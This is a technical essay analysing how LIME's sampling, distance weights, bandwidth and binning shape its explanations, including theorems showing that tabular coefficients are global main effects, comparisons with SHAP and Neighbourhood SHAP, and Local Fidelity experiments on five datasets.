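LIME's sample of text is one-sided, as it is for images. LIME only removes words, so the sample never includes a comment with a word added or replaced by a synonym, even though a reader might consider such a comment very similar to the original.

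### Where the premise holds

The second premise holds if the same stored model outputs can be used to explain every instance. With tables, under the default settings, an analyst could draw 5,000 artificial rows, run f on them once and explain every applicant from those outputs, changing only the 1s and 0s and the weights. The premise therefore holds in full for tables, even though the samples are not strictly uniform. Any locality has to come from the bins and the weights, or from the weights alone when the bins are off.

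Reusing the outputs would not work for images or text, because the perturbations of one photograph or comment are useless for explaining another. It also would not work properly for tables with `sample_around_instance` on and the bins off, because the samples drawn for one applicant are centred in the wrong place for the next. In these cases, only the weaker form of the argument applies, which is that the samples follow the instance but spread too widely. This objection is more serious for images, where almost every mask hides many patches, than for short texts, where a useful share of the sample differs from the original by only one word.

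## Whether weighting by distance restores locality

Defenders of LIME can reply that its weights, not its samples, make it local. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on the kernel to give distant perturbations little weight, and say this makes the method fairly robust to sampling noise. If the weighting works, every loan applicant's explanation can use the same artificial rows, because each surrogate will mainly fit the rows that resemble its applicant.

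### Why the defence is right in principle

Weighting samples has the same effect as drawing them from a different distribution, as Tan and colleagues prove in a few lines. With P for the sampling distribution, π for the weight and ℓ for the surrogate's loss, as before, the average weighted loss is

Σ P(z) · π(z) · ℓ(z) = Z · Σ Q(z) · ℓ(z), where Q(z) = P(z) · π(z) / Z

Z is the average weight under P, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in Q add up to 1. Because Z is the same for every surrogate, the surrogate with the smallest weighted loss over P also has the smallest unweighted loss over Q. With unlimited samples and no penalty on the coefficients, weighting therefore gives the same surrogate as sampling from Q.

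In the earlier example of the parabola f(x) = x², the samples are uniform between −1 and 2 and the instance is at −0.5. If the kernel gives weight 1 to samples between −1 and 0 and weight 0 to the rest, Q is the uniform distribution between −1 and 0. The fitted slope is then −1, which is the correct slope at the instance. The analyst wastes two thirds of her queries, because those samples get weight 0.

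A smooth kernel gives results between the local and global ones. The LIME package uses the kernel exp(−D²/(2ν²)), with ν as the bandwidth. (The 2 appears because the code, in Hugging Face's copy, takes the square root of the formula in the original paper.) If P is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², then Q is also normal. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME, give its mean and variance for an instance at x₀:

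mean = (ν²μ + s²x₀) / (ν² + s²)

variance = ν²s² / (ν² + s²)

A small ν moves the mean towards the instance, and a large ν leaves it near the middle of the data. For the parabola, the fitted slope is twice the mean of Q. If P has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, like the uniform sample, the slopes at x₀ = −0.5 are:

| Bandwidth ν | Fitted slope (true slope −1) |
|---|---|
| No weights | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
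| 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.65 (the package's default for one feature) | −0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | −0.97 |

Weighting by distance therefore restores locality here if the bandwidth is small enough. The default bandwidth gives the right sign but little more than a quarter of the true slope. At ν = 0.1, 5,000 weighted points are about as informative as 420 equally weighted ones, which is plenty for fitting a straight line precisely.

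### The default bandwidth for tables

When the features are binned, D² equals k, the number of the table's d features on which a perturbation and the instance fall in different bins. The weight is therefore exp(−k/(2ν²)).

Published accounts give different defaults for the bandwidth ν. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75d), so a perturbation that differs on every feature would have a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper gives 0.75d, which would raise that weight to 0.91 for a table with ten features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the squared bandwidth as 0.75√d.

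The correct bandwidth is ν = 0.75√d, where d is the number of features, because the LIME code multiplies the square root of the number of columns by 0.75 and the official documentation gives the same value. A perturbation that differs on k features therefore has a weight of exp(−k/(1.125d)). The farthest possible perturbation, which differs on every feature, has a weight of exp(−0.889), or about 0.41. A typical one, which differs on three quarters of the features, has a weight of about 0.51. Neither weight depends on the number of features, because the squared bandwidth grows in proportion to d.

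It may seem that a weight of 0.41 at least cuts the influence of distant rows by more than half. But few rows are much closer, so nearly all of them lose about the same amount, and the fit depends only on relative weights. The equivalence with resampling shows how little changes. With four equally likely bins, an unweighted perturbation shares the instance's bin on 25% of features. Under Q, the share is

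0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 · exp(−1/(1.125d)))

Under LIME's default distance weights, with each feature split into quartile bins, the weighted share of samples that fall in the same bin as the explained instance on a given feature is 34% for two features, 26.7% for ten and 25.3% for fifty, compared with 25% without weighting. With ten features, the weights therefore raise the average number of shared bins from 2.5 to 2.7.

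Weighting has little more effect when LIME does not bin the features. LIME then measures distance in standard deviations, and the formula for the mean of Q applies to each feature. With ten features, the weights move the centre of the sample only 15% of the way from the training mean to the instance. For the applicant who earns 120,000, when the average applicant earns 45,000, the weighted sample of incomes is centred at about 56,300. Weighting raises the share of the sample within 10,000 of her income from 1.3% to 2.2%.

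Some software that builds on LIME uses an even wider kernel. DIANNA, which includes a wrapper for LIME, lists a default width of 25 for tabular data in its documentation. With ten binned features, a kernel of that width would give even the farthest perturbation a weight of 0.99.

### Images and text

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues' paper suggests the straight-line distance, but the package's documentation lists cosine distance as the default, with a bandwidth of 0.25. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) also describes the original implementation as comparing masks by their cosine. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, work out what this means for a mask that hides a share t of the patches:

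weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 · 0.25²))

| Share of patches hidden | Default weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

This kernel gives less weight to heavily masked pictures. But each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden, so about 99% of the masks for a picture with 20 patches hide between 5 and 15 of them. Almost none are close to the original, so the kernel has few nearby samples to weight heavily.

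Text is different, even though the weights are the same. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) explains that the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 and uses a bandwidth of 25, which is equivalent to 0.25. LIME's sampler for text, however, is just as likely to remove one word as ten. Applying the default weights to each sampler gives these averages:

| What LIME perturbs | Parts changed, without weights | Parts changed, with default weights |
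|---|---|---|
| A table row with 10 features | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| An image with 20 patches | 10 | 9.2 |
| A comment with 20 different words | 10.5 | 6.2 |

The default weights are useful for text because the sample already contains many comments close to the original. For tables and images, they barely change the sample.

Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this consequence for images. They built a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise, then used LIME to explain its output for a handwritten digit, replacing hidden patches with black. If the shape covered p patches, hiding any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0, so a local comparison would give each patch a coefficient of 1. With 1,000 masks and the default penalty, LIME gave each about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.125 for four patches. An unweighted fit gives the same value, because the other three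 patches are all visible in only one mask in eight.

### What goes wrong with a narrow kernel

Reducing the bandwidth makes the neighbourhood smaller, but it leaves fewer samples with enough weight to affect the fit noticeably. The *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how many remain, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when n samples have equal weights, and is close to 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight.

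For a table with ten features, four equally likely bins and 5,000 perturbations, the trade-off looks like this (leaving out the instance itself, which LIME adds to the sample with weight 1):

| Bandwidth ν | Shared bins out of ten, after weighting | Effective sample size | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2.7 | 4,920 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2,830 | 151 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 750 | 15 |
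| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 10.0 | less than 1 | 0.005 |

No row has both a close neighbourhood and enough data. At ν = 0.5, the weighted perturbations share seven bins with the instance, close enough that an applicant might accept them as similar. But the fit needs at least 11 points, and the effective sample size is 2.5. The analyst would need about 22,000 perturbations to raise that size to 11, and far more for a precise fit.

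The last column matters because the package's default regression adds a penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients multiplied by 1. When the weights add up to thousands, this penalty makes almost no difference. When they add up to 0.14, the regression can reduce its total loss most by setting the coefficients close to zero, however badly the surrogate then fits. For a single feature, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by roughly

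Wv / (Wv + 1)

where W is the sum of the weights and v is the variance of the feature's 0s and 1s, about 0.2 here. The coefficient keeps 99.8% of its size at the default bandwidth and about 3% at ν = 0.5. An analyst who chose a narrow kernel to get a local explanation would see ten coefficients near zero, and might conclude that none of the features matters for this applicant.

DEEL warns of the same problem in the documentation for its own explanation toolkit. It advises users to scale the kernel width with the size of the input, because otherwise all the similarities will be close to zero and the results will be poor.

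*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* concludes that as the kernel narrows, LIME approaches leave-one-out, the change in the model's output when one part is missing and everything else stays in place. That is a local comparison, and its result is usually not zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states instead that the coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth does, even without a penalty. This can't be true in general, because the same paper derives a formula for linear models in which the coefficients don't depend on the bandwidth. The shrinking seen in practice therefore comes from the penalty and the shortage of nearby samples, rather than from locality itself.

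### What narrowing cannot fix in a table with bins

Even with unlimited samples and no penalty, a narrow kernel cannot make the explanation more local than the bins allow. LIME's distance only records whether two values share a bin, so the next bin is as far away as the most distant one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that a perturbation can be very close to the instance in value and still count as far away because it lies just across a bin boundary.

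In the narrow limit, a feature's coefficient compares the instance's bin with the other three, while the remaining features stay in the instance's bins. Suppose the lowest income bin in the bank's data ends exactly at the cut-off of 20,000, and an applicant who earns 60,000 scores 0.3, as would anyone with the same missed payments who earns more than the cut-off. Moving her to another income bin gives a score of 0 in the lowest bin and 0.3 in each of the other two, an average of 0.2. The coefficient for "income in this range" is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, although earning a few thousand more or less would not change her score.

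The bandwidth makes no difference when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, however curved those effects are. In that case, the formulas in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reduce each coefficient to the feature's average effect in the instance's bin minus its average effect in the other bins. All the other bins count as equally far away, so changing the bandwidth can't give the nearer ones more weight.

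### GLIME's measurements

Tan and colleagues attribute much of LIME's instability, meaning that repeated runs give different explanations, to narrow kernels. In their example, a picture has 20 patches, σ is 0.25, and a mask that hides k patches gets a weight of exp(−k/σ²). Hiding one patch gives a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. Hiding ten, the typical number, gives about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the masks therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the regularization penalty determines the result.

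These weights do not describe the official package with its default settings. Tan and colleagues say in their appendix that they used straight-line distance, following the original paper's suggestion. They kept the bandwidth of 0.25, which is the package's default for cosine distance. Cosine distances between masks never exceed 1, while the straight-line distance is already 1 for a single hidden patch and about 3.2 for ten. The same bandwidth therefore gives a wide kernel with cosine distance and an extremely narrow one with straight-line distance. A half-masked picture keeps a weight of about 0.50 in the package, compared with 10⁻⁷⁰ in their calculation. They demonstrate the danger of a narrow kernel, which an analyst could produce by changing the distance setting alone.

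The proposed remedy, GLIME-Binomial, uses the equivalence between weighting and resampling. It draws masks directly from Q instead of flipping fair coins and weighting the masks afterwards. For this kernel, that means keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and giving every sample a weight of 1. Both methods approach the same explanation as the number of samples grows, apart from the effect of the penalty, but they may need very different numbers of samples.

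Tan and colleagues prove how many samples are enough for each method to come within a chosen distance of its limit. For LIME, this number grows by a factor of more than 256 with each extra patch. For GLIME-Binomial, it grows as the fifth power of the number of patches, apart from a logarithmic factor. Both numbers also grow exponentially as the kernel narrows, LIME's faster. LIME may need fewer samples than this, since the sample sizes are proven sufficient but not necessary. For the package's own cosine weights, Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound that grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of patches, with no exponential growth.

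The experiments give more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues explained a ResNet18 image classifier's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 patches with the largest coefficients across runs. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. LIME's index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches. They report that GLIME-Binomial, and another version that adds random noise to the picture, were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

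Removing the weights made LIME more stable at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, which supports their diagnosis. Removing the penalty helped only slightly. At σ = 5, where even heavily masked pictures keep substantial weight, neither change made much difference.

GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index of 0.952 at σ = 0.25, with only 128 samples, shows that its runs agree, but not that they identify the patches that matter. By GLIME's formula, each patch is hidden with a probability of about one in nine million. In 1,024 samples of a picture with 100 patches, the expected total number of hidden patches is about 0.01, so practically every sample is the untouched photograph. If GLIME's code has the package's extra factor of 2 in the kernel, each patch is hidden about once in 3,000 samples, which is still too rare to measure its effect. A regression can't identify which patches matter from copies of the same picture.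 It may well return the same uninformative ranking every time, which would explain the high index.

### Choosing a bandwidth

With the package's method, the analyst has to find a bandwidth that avoids both failures. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of the course book mentioned earlier, Kopper tested how easy this is, using the R version of LIME without bins. In the first test, a random forest had learned a wave-shaped curve. Near one instance, a line with a slope of −4.5 described the forest's predictions well. LIME found this line with a bandwidth of 0.08, but with a bandwidth of 2 it gave an average slope of 0.64.

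In a second test, one feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. Bandwidths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right local slope. Larger bandwidths gave an average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave coefficients that varied greatly from run to run. The range of good bandwidths shrank when Kopper made the model more complicated. For a model that was linear everywhere, all but very small bandwidths worked, as expected from the argument about linear models.

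Kopper suggests using the smallest bandwidth that gives stable coefficients. This was possible in the simulations, but it often failed on real data. Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle hires in Washington, D.C., and recorded which three features LIME selected in repeated runs at each bandwidth. For one day, temperature, wind speed and weather were a fairly clear local explanation at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1. For several other days, no range of bandwidths gave a stable local explanation. As the kernel widened, LIME's selections changed from erratic ones directly to the globally important features.

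With a real black-box model, the analyst also can't check a candidate bandwidth against the true local slope, as Kopper could in the simulations. The surrogate's fit to the weighted samples is a poor guide, because a kernel narrow enough to contain only one point allows a perfect fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate can be unfaithful to the model if the neighbourhood is too large. In a simulation from *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller kernel widths recovered the local structure more clearly, but the paper reports no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width when that structure is unknown.

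The choice of bandwidth, ν, can determine whether a feature appears to matter and in which direction. In their first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a simplified LIME that measures distances between the actual feature values. They used it to explain the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. At ν = 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at ν = 0.53 the second was zero. They later showed that this can't happen to a linear model under the package's own weights. But for a nonlinear model of wine data, they found that changing the bandwidth could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

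*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large bandwidth, which avoids the range of bandwidths where coefficients shrink or change sign, and describes the package's default as satisfactory. But it also notes that weighting with a large bandwidth is equivalent to giving every perturbation a weight of 1. Analysts who follow the advice therefore get stable explanations but lose the locality that the weights were supposed to provide, and only the bins still tie the explanation to the instance.

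This conflict between stability and locality comes from sampling widely and then discarding most of the sample. When Tan and colleagues instead drew 1,024 masks directly from the narrower distribution, the Jaccard index was 0.77 at σ = 0.5, 0.73 at σ = 1 and 0.66 at σ = 5. At these bandwidths, where the masks hide enough patches to be informative, smaller neighbourhoods gave more stable explanations.

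## What the coefficients mean when samples cover the whole space

If LIME uses the same artificial rows for every loan applicant and the weights hardly change the sample, every applicant should get the same coefficients. Under the default settings, however, an applicant who earns 15,000 and one who earns 60,000 get different ones. This looks like a serious objection to the argument, because a defender of LIME could take it as evidence that the explanations are local.

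The differences arise because the surrogate's features depend on which bins the instance falls in. The explanation therefore varies with the instance, but that doesn't mean it describes the instance's neighbourhood. A theorem about LIME's default method for tabular data shows what it describes instead.

### The theorem

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, and gives a formula for those values. It is simplest when the kernel is so wide that every weight is 1:

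coefficient of feature j = p/(p − 1) × (E[f | feature j in the instance's bin] − E[f])

- E[f] is the model's average output over all the artificial rows.
- E[f | feature j in the instance's bin] is its average over the rows whose feature j falls in the same bin as the instance's. The other features can take any value in their ranges.
- p is the number of bins per feature. It is 4 by default, so the factor in front is 4/3.

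Suppose f averages 0.35 over all rows and 0.5 over the rows in an applicant's income bin. Her coefficient for income is 4/3 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.2. Rows in the other three income bins must average 0.3, and 0.5 − 0.3 is also 0.2. The factor 4/3 turns a comparison with all rows into a comparison with the rows outside the bin.

The derivation uses only basic regression theory. Let z be 1 for rows that fall in the same bin as the instance on feature j, and 0 for the rest.

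1. LIME draws each feature separately, so the 1s and 0s for different features are independent. In a regression on independent features, each coefficient is the same as if its feature were the only one, namely the covariance of z and f divided by the variance of z.
2. Since z is 1 with probability 1/p, its variance is (1/p)(1 − 1/p).
3. The covariance is E[zf] − E[z]E[f], which equals (1/p)(E[f | in the bin] − E[f]).
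4. Dividing the covariance by the variance cancels 1/p and leaves the factor 1/(1 − 1/p), which is p/(p − 1).

The full theorem covers every bandwidth. Its formula has the same structure, but it averages over the weighted sample and replaces 1/p with the weighted share of rows in the instance's bin. With ten features, the default weights barely change this share, so the simple formula is a good approximation.

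The theorem assumes that f is bounded and that LIME uses no penalty and no feature selection. It guarantees accuracy only for enormous samples, such as more than 10¹⁷ perturbations for ten features, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1. In the same paper's experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, however, 100 runs with only 5,000 perturbations each gave coefficients that clustered around the predicted values. The predictions also held for small decision trees and for models built from bell-shaped functions.

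### A global effect looked up at one value

The coefficient is a main effect. It measures how far the model's average output shifts when feature j stays in one bin and the other features vary over the whole sampling distribution. The instance being explained determines only which bin that is.

An analyst could therefore compute every explanation in advance. Ten features with four bins each have 40 main effects, and each explanation uses one per feature. These 40 numbers combine into 1,048,576 different explanations, so LIME's output can vary widely between applicants without describing the neighbourhood of any of them.

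LIME's coefficients can also be read from partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of one feature. If the analyst draws the plot from LIME's own samples, the coefficient is 4/3 times the difference between the curve's average height in the instance's bin and its average height overall. A LIME explanation of ten features amounts to one reading from each of ten such plots. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced these plots in 2001, and *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) classes them as a global explanation method.

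A coefficient can also hide the same local variation as a partial dependence plot. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that these plots may hide significant local variation when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the bank's model, income and missed payments interact because missed payments count only when income is above the cut-off of 20,000. Suppose that the lowest income bin ends at the cut-off and that artificial applicants above it score 0.6 on average. Everyone above the cut-off then gets an income coefficient of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but falling below it would lower a score of 0.9 by three times as much as a score of 0.3.

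### Two examples with four bins

Suppose a fraud detector outputs 1 if a payment is in the top quarter by amount, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.25. For a payment in the top bin, the coefficient for amount is 4/3 × (1 − 0.25) = 1. For a payment in any other bin, it is 4/3 × (0 − 0.25) = −1/3.

| Payment's percentile by amount | Output | Would a shift of two percentile points change the output? | Coefficient |
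|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0 | No | −1/3 |
| 74th | 0 | Yes | −1/3 |
| 76th | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 95th | 1 | No | 1 |

Slightly increasing the amount would trigger the detector for the second payment but not the first, yet both get the same coefficient. The coefficients are the same at every bandwidth because this model depends on only one feature.

Two interacting features can both have coefficients of zero even when the model depends on them. Suppose a model outputs 1, meaning that a jacket fits, if the jacket's and the wearer's sizes are both in the lower half of their ranges or both in the upper half, and 0 otherwise. Half of the artificial wearers match the jacket whatever bin its size is in, so the average output is 0.5 in every bin and 0.5 overall. The same is true of the wearer's size, so both coefficients are zero for every instance.

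Both sizes affect the output for any customer. If a small customer swaps a jacket from the lowest bin for one from another bin chosen at random, the output changes in two cases out of three. An extremely narrow kernel would give a coefficient of 2/3. LIME's default weights give about 0.08 if the table has only these two features, and about 0.015 if it has ten. With 5,000 perturbations the standard error is about 0.016, so in the ten-feature table the analyst could hardly tell the coefficient from noise.

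### Identical explanations, reversed signs and missing features

In an experiment with a nonlinear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg drew new instances from the same bins as an original instance and confirmed that the explanations differed only by sampling noise. The surrogate's output is therefore the same for all these instances, so it can't match f at each of them unless f is constant there.

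A coefficient's sign can depend on the bandwidth when features interact. Suppose the jacket model also subtracts 0.1 from its output for jackets in the lowest bin, and LIME explains the prediction for a small jacket and a small customer in a ten-feature table. The subtraction contributes −0.1 to the jacket's coefficient at any bandwidth, while the match's contribution grows from almost nothing to 2/3 as the kernel narrows. The coefficient is about −0.085 at the default bandwidth of 2.37, crosses zero at a bandwidth near 0.97, and reaches about 0.31 at a bandwidth of 0.5. The negative sign correctly describes the small jacket's average effect across customers, while the positive sign correctly describes its effect for this customer.

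For linear models the bandwidth has no effect, but the number of bins does. The coefficient is the slope of f multiplied by the gap between the feature's average in the instance's bin and its average in the other bins. Take a slope of 3 and training values spread evenly from −10 to 10:

| Instance | Coefficient with four bins | Coefficient with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
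| 9 | 30 | 30 |

With five bins, both −1 and 1 lie in the middle bin, which has the same average as the others. Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five in an experiment with a ten-feature linear model, and all ten coefficients fell almost to zero. They object that a change in binning should not erase meaningful features.

In the first row, the coefficient is −10 even though raising the feature raises the output everywhere. The sign shows whether the instance's bin has a lower or higher average output than the other bins, not which way the output would move if the feature increased.

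### What the coefficients get right

Some of the theorem's consequences favour LIME. When LIME explains a linear model, each feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative, or slope, in that feature, as Garreau and von Luxburg had already found in their first, simplified analysis. But a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so this proportionality can't show whether a method is local.

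They also tried a nonlinear model of Boston house prices, and the coefficients roughly agreed with predictions based on the model's slopes at the instance. This is better evidence of locality, but it comes from their simplified LIME, which uses a different distance measure and a bandwidth of 1, rather than from the package.

Features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This holds for any bounded model, including ones with interactions. In an experiment on wine data with a model that ignored six features, LIME gave all six features coefficients close to zero. An analyst can therefore trust that a clearly non-zero coefficient belongs to a feature the model uses somewhere in the input space.

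A feature with a nonzero coefficient may not matter near the instance. Suppose a model of two features outputs 1 in a single cell of the four-by-four grid of bins, and 0 in the other 15. In the wide limit, an instance inside that cell gets a coefficient of 1/4 for each feature. An instance at the far end of the same column also gets 1/4 for the first feature, even though the model's output is constant around it. With the default weights, the first feature's coefficient is 0.34 for the first instance and 0.22 for the second. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* demonstrates this with a decision tree, and notes that instances line up this way less often when there are many features.

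### Shapley values and the reference population

SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, explains predictions with *Shapley values* from game theory. It compares the instance with a *reference population*, often a sample of the training data. The method starts from a random member of this population and changes its features to the instance's values one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is changed. The values for all features add up to the model's output for the instance minus its average output over the population.

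When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average output over the reference population. For f(x) = x² and a reference population spread evenly between −1 and 2, the average output is 1, so the Shapley value at x = −0.5 is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. This is how far the prediction lies from the average, but it doesn't measure how the output would respond to a change in x. The Shapley value at x = 0.5 is also −0.75, although the slope is −1 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5.

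For models without interactions, a feature's Shapley value is nearly the same as its LIME coefficient. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that the Shapley value for such models is E[f | feature j at the instance's value] − E[f]. LIME's formula differs only in that it uses a bin instead of the exact value and multiplies by p/(p − 1).

If the features are independent, each Shapley value equals the feature's main effect plus half of every two-way interaction that involves it, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. In the jacket example, where both main effects are zero, a matching pair scores 0.5 above average, and the jacket and the wearer get 0.25 each. SHAP therefore detects the interaction, which LIME misses. However, according to *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), SHAP merges main effects and interactions,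 so a reader can't tell them apart.

Including interactions does not make the values purely local. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ when a sixth feature, acting as a switch, is at or below zero, and x₃ + x₄ when it is above. All features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Consider an instance with the switch below zero, x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8:

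| Feature | Effect of a small change near the instance | LIME coefficient in the wide limit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Equal to the change | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| x₃ | None | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Both methods rank x₃ above x₁, although changing x₃ would not affect the output unless the switch changed too. The Shapley value of x₃ is not zero because the calculation sometimes changes x₃ while the switch still has a random person's value, which is above zero half the time. Shapley values give an active feature three times the weight of an inactive one, whereas LIME's formula treats them the same.

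Amoukou and Brunel also tested how often each method's top features were the locally active ones. LIME scored 53% on this model, close to the score expected from its main effects. A global method that ranks features the same way for every instance scored about the same, at 50%. Shapley values scored only 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, since exact values should score about 80% if the switch is left out of the ranking.

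### A reference population near the instance

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) argues that a global reference population can mislead people interested in local behaviour. In its example, the output is 2x₂² if x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With both features normally distributed around zero and x₂ fixed at 2, the Shapley value of x₁ is 3.75 everywhere above zero and −3.75 below. An instance at x₁ = 0.01 therefore gets the same value as one at 3, although only the first is close to the boundary. LIME's attribution was also constant on each side in the paper's tests.

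Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to members of the reference population that are closer to the instance. With a very large bandwidth, it gives ordinary Shapley values. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, all the values shrink to zero too, because the instance is then compared only with near-copies of itself.

The choice of population changed the signs of some Shapley values on real data. For an unusually hot day in a dataset of bicycle hires, the ordinary Shapley value of temperature was positive, while the neighbourhood version with a small bandwidth was negative. Both signs were consistent with the data, since temperature and hires had a correlation of 0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days with similar temperatures. For a house in an area with many lower-status residents, the sign for that feature changed from negative to positive, and the correlations were −0.76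 overall and 0.15 among similar areas. The local correlations are weak, and correlations in data are only indirect evidence about a model, but the reversals show that the choice of population can matter for individual cases.

An image experiment also supports this. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) reports that SHAP could discard unimportant features when it used only variations close to the picture, but hardly did so when it also used almost empty pictures.

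Shapley values computed against a local reference population are still not slopes. Herren and colleagues explained the output of −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). With independent features centred on zero, the Shapley values were −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With a narrow population centred on the instance, all three were zero, because a linear model's average output over such a population equals its output at the instance.

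The parabola shows the same difference. Let the neighbourhood run 0.5 to each side of the instance:

| Instance | Slope | Shapley value, global population | Shapley value, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.083 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.25 | −0.083 |

The neighbourhood values are all the same because the parabola curves equally everywhere, so each instance lies the same distance below the average of its neighbours. A line fitted to the same neighbourhoods would recover all three slopes. The weighted population in Neighbourhood SHAP follows the data and needn't be centred on the instance. Most days similar to a very hot one are slightly cooler, so the method could give a meaningful sign for the hot day.

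Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer their method as a complement to ordinary Shapley values, and suggest plotting the results over a range of bandwidths. This fits the view in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) that changing the reference population changes the quantity being estimated, rather than making the estimate better or worse. A rejected applicant could reasonably ask how she compares with all applicants, or with those who resemble her. She would need a third calculation to learn what a small change in her income would do.

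## Experiments in which global features hide local ones

The formulas for LIME's coefficients predict that a feature that matters across much of the input space can dominate the explanation of a case where it has no effect. To test this, experimenters need cases where they know or can measure which features matter nearby. Laugel and colleagues started with a dataset simple enough to draw.

### The half-moons

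The half-moons dataset has two features and two classes, which form interlocking crescents of points. Laugel and colleagues generated 1,000 points, trained a random forest on some of them and measured an *AUC* of 0.93 on the rest. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. One crescent lies mostly above the other, so the straight line that best separates them is roughly horizontal. The forest's boundary winds between the crescents and runs almost vertically in places.

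Laugel and colleagues used LIME to explain the forest's predictions for three points in different parts of the picture. For each point, they drew the surrogate's class boundary, the line where its output is 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's nearest boundary ran in a different direction at each point. For one point, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped downwards. A reader of that explanation would think that the two features push the prediction in opposite directions, when near that point they push it the same way.

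Three points prove little, so Laugel and colleagues also defined a score, which they call Local Fidelity:

1. Draw a ball around the instance. Its radius is a share of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset.
2. Fill the ball evenly with new points.
3. Get the forest's class and the surrogate's output for each point.
4. Compute the surrogate's AUC, treating the forest's classes as correct.

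The ball is not used to fit the surrogate. AUC depends only on how the surrogate ranks the points, and a linear formula's ranking depends only on the signs and relative sizes of its coefficients, so the score tests what people read in the explanation.

For all three points, LIME scored much worse in small balls than in large ones. Across the whole test set, mapped with a radius of 0.3, LIME scored poorly where the forest's local boundary differs from its overall boundary, which is also where a global description would fail.

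### Three methods on five datasets

A narrower kernel might have fixed this, so Laugel and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Default LIME** samples from a normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset and uses the package's default kernel.
- **LIME-K** uses the same sampler with a narrower kernel, whose width they tuned for each dataset.
- **Local Surrogate**, their own method, searches outwards from the instance until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class. It then draws points evenly from a ball of radius 0.3 around that point and fits the surrogate to them without weights.

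Besides the half-moons, they used four public datasets, on breast tumours, credit card defaults, the popularity of news articles and tennis matches. For each, they trained a random forest of 200 trees on the numerical features. The table gives the average Local Fidelity over the test cases:

| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
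| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

(The radius of the test ball was 0.05. For the half-moons, the paper's text gives 0.2 instead.)

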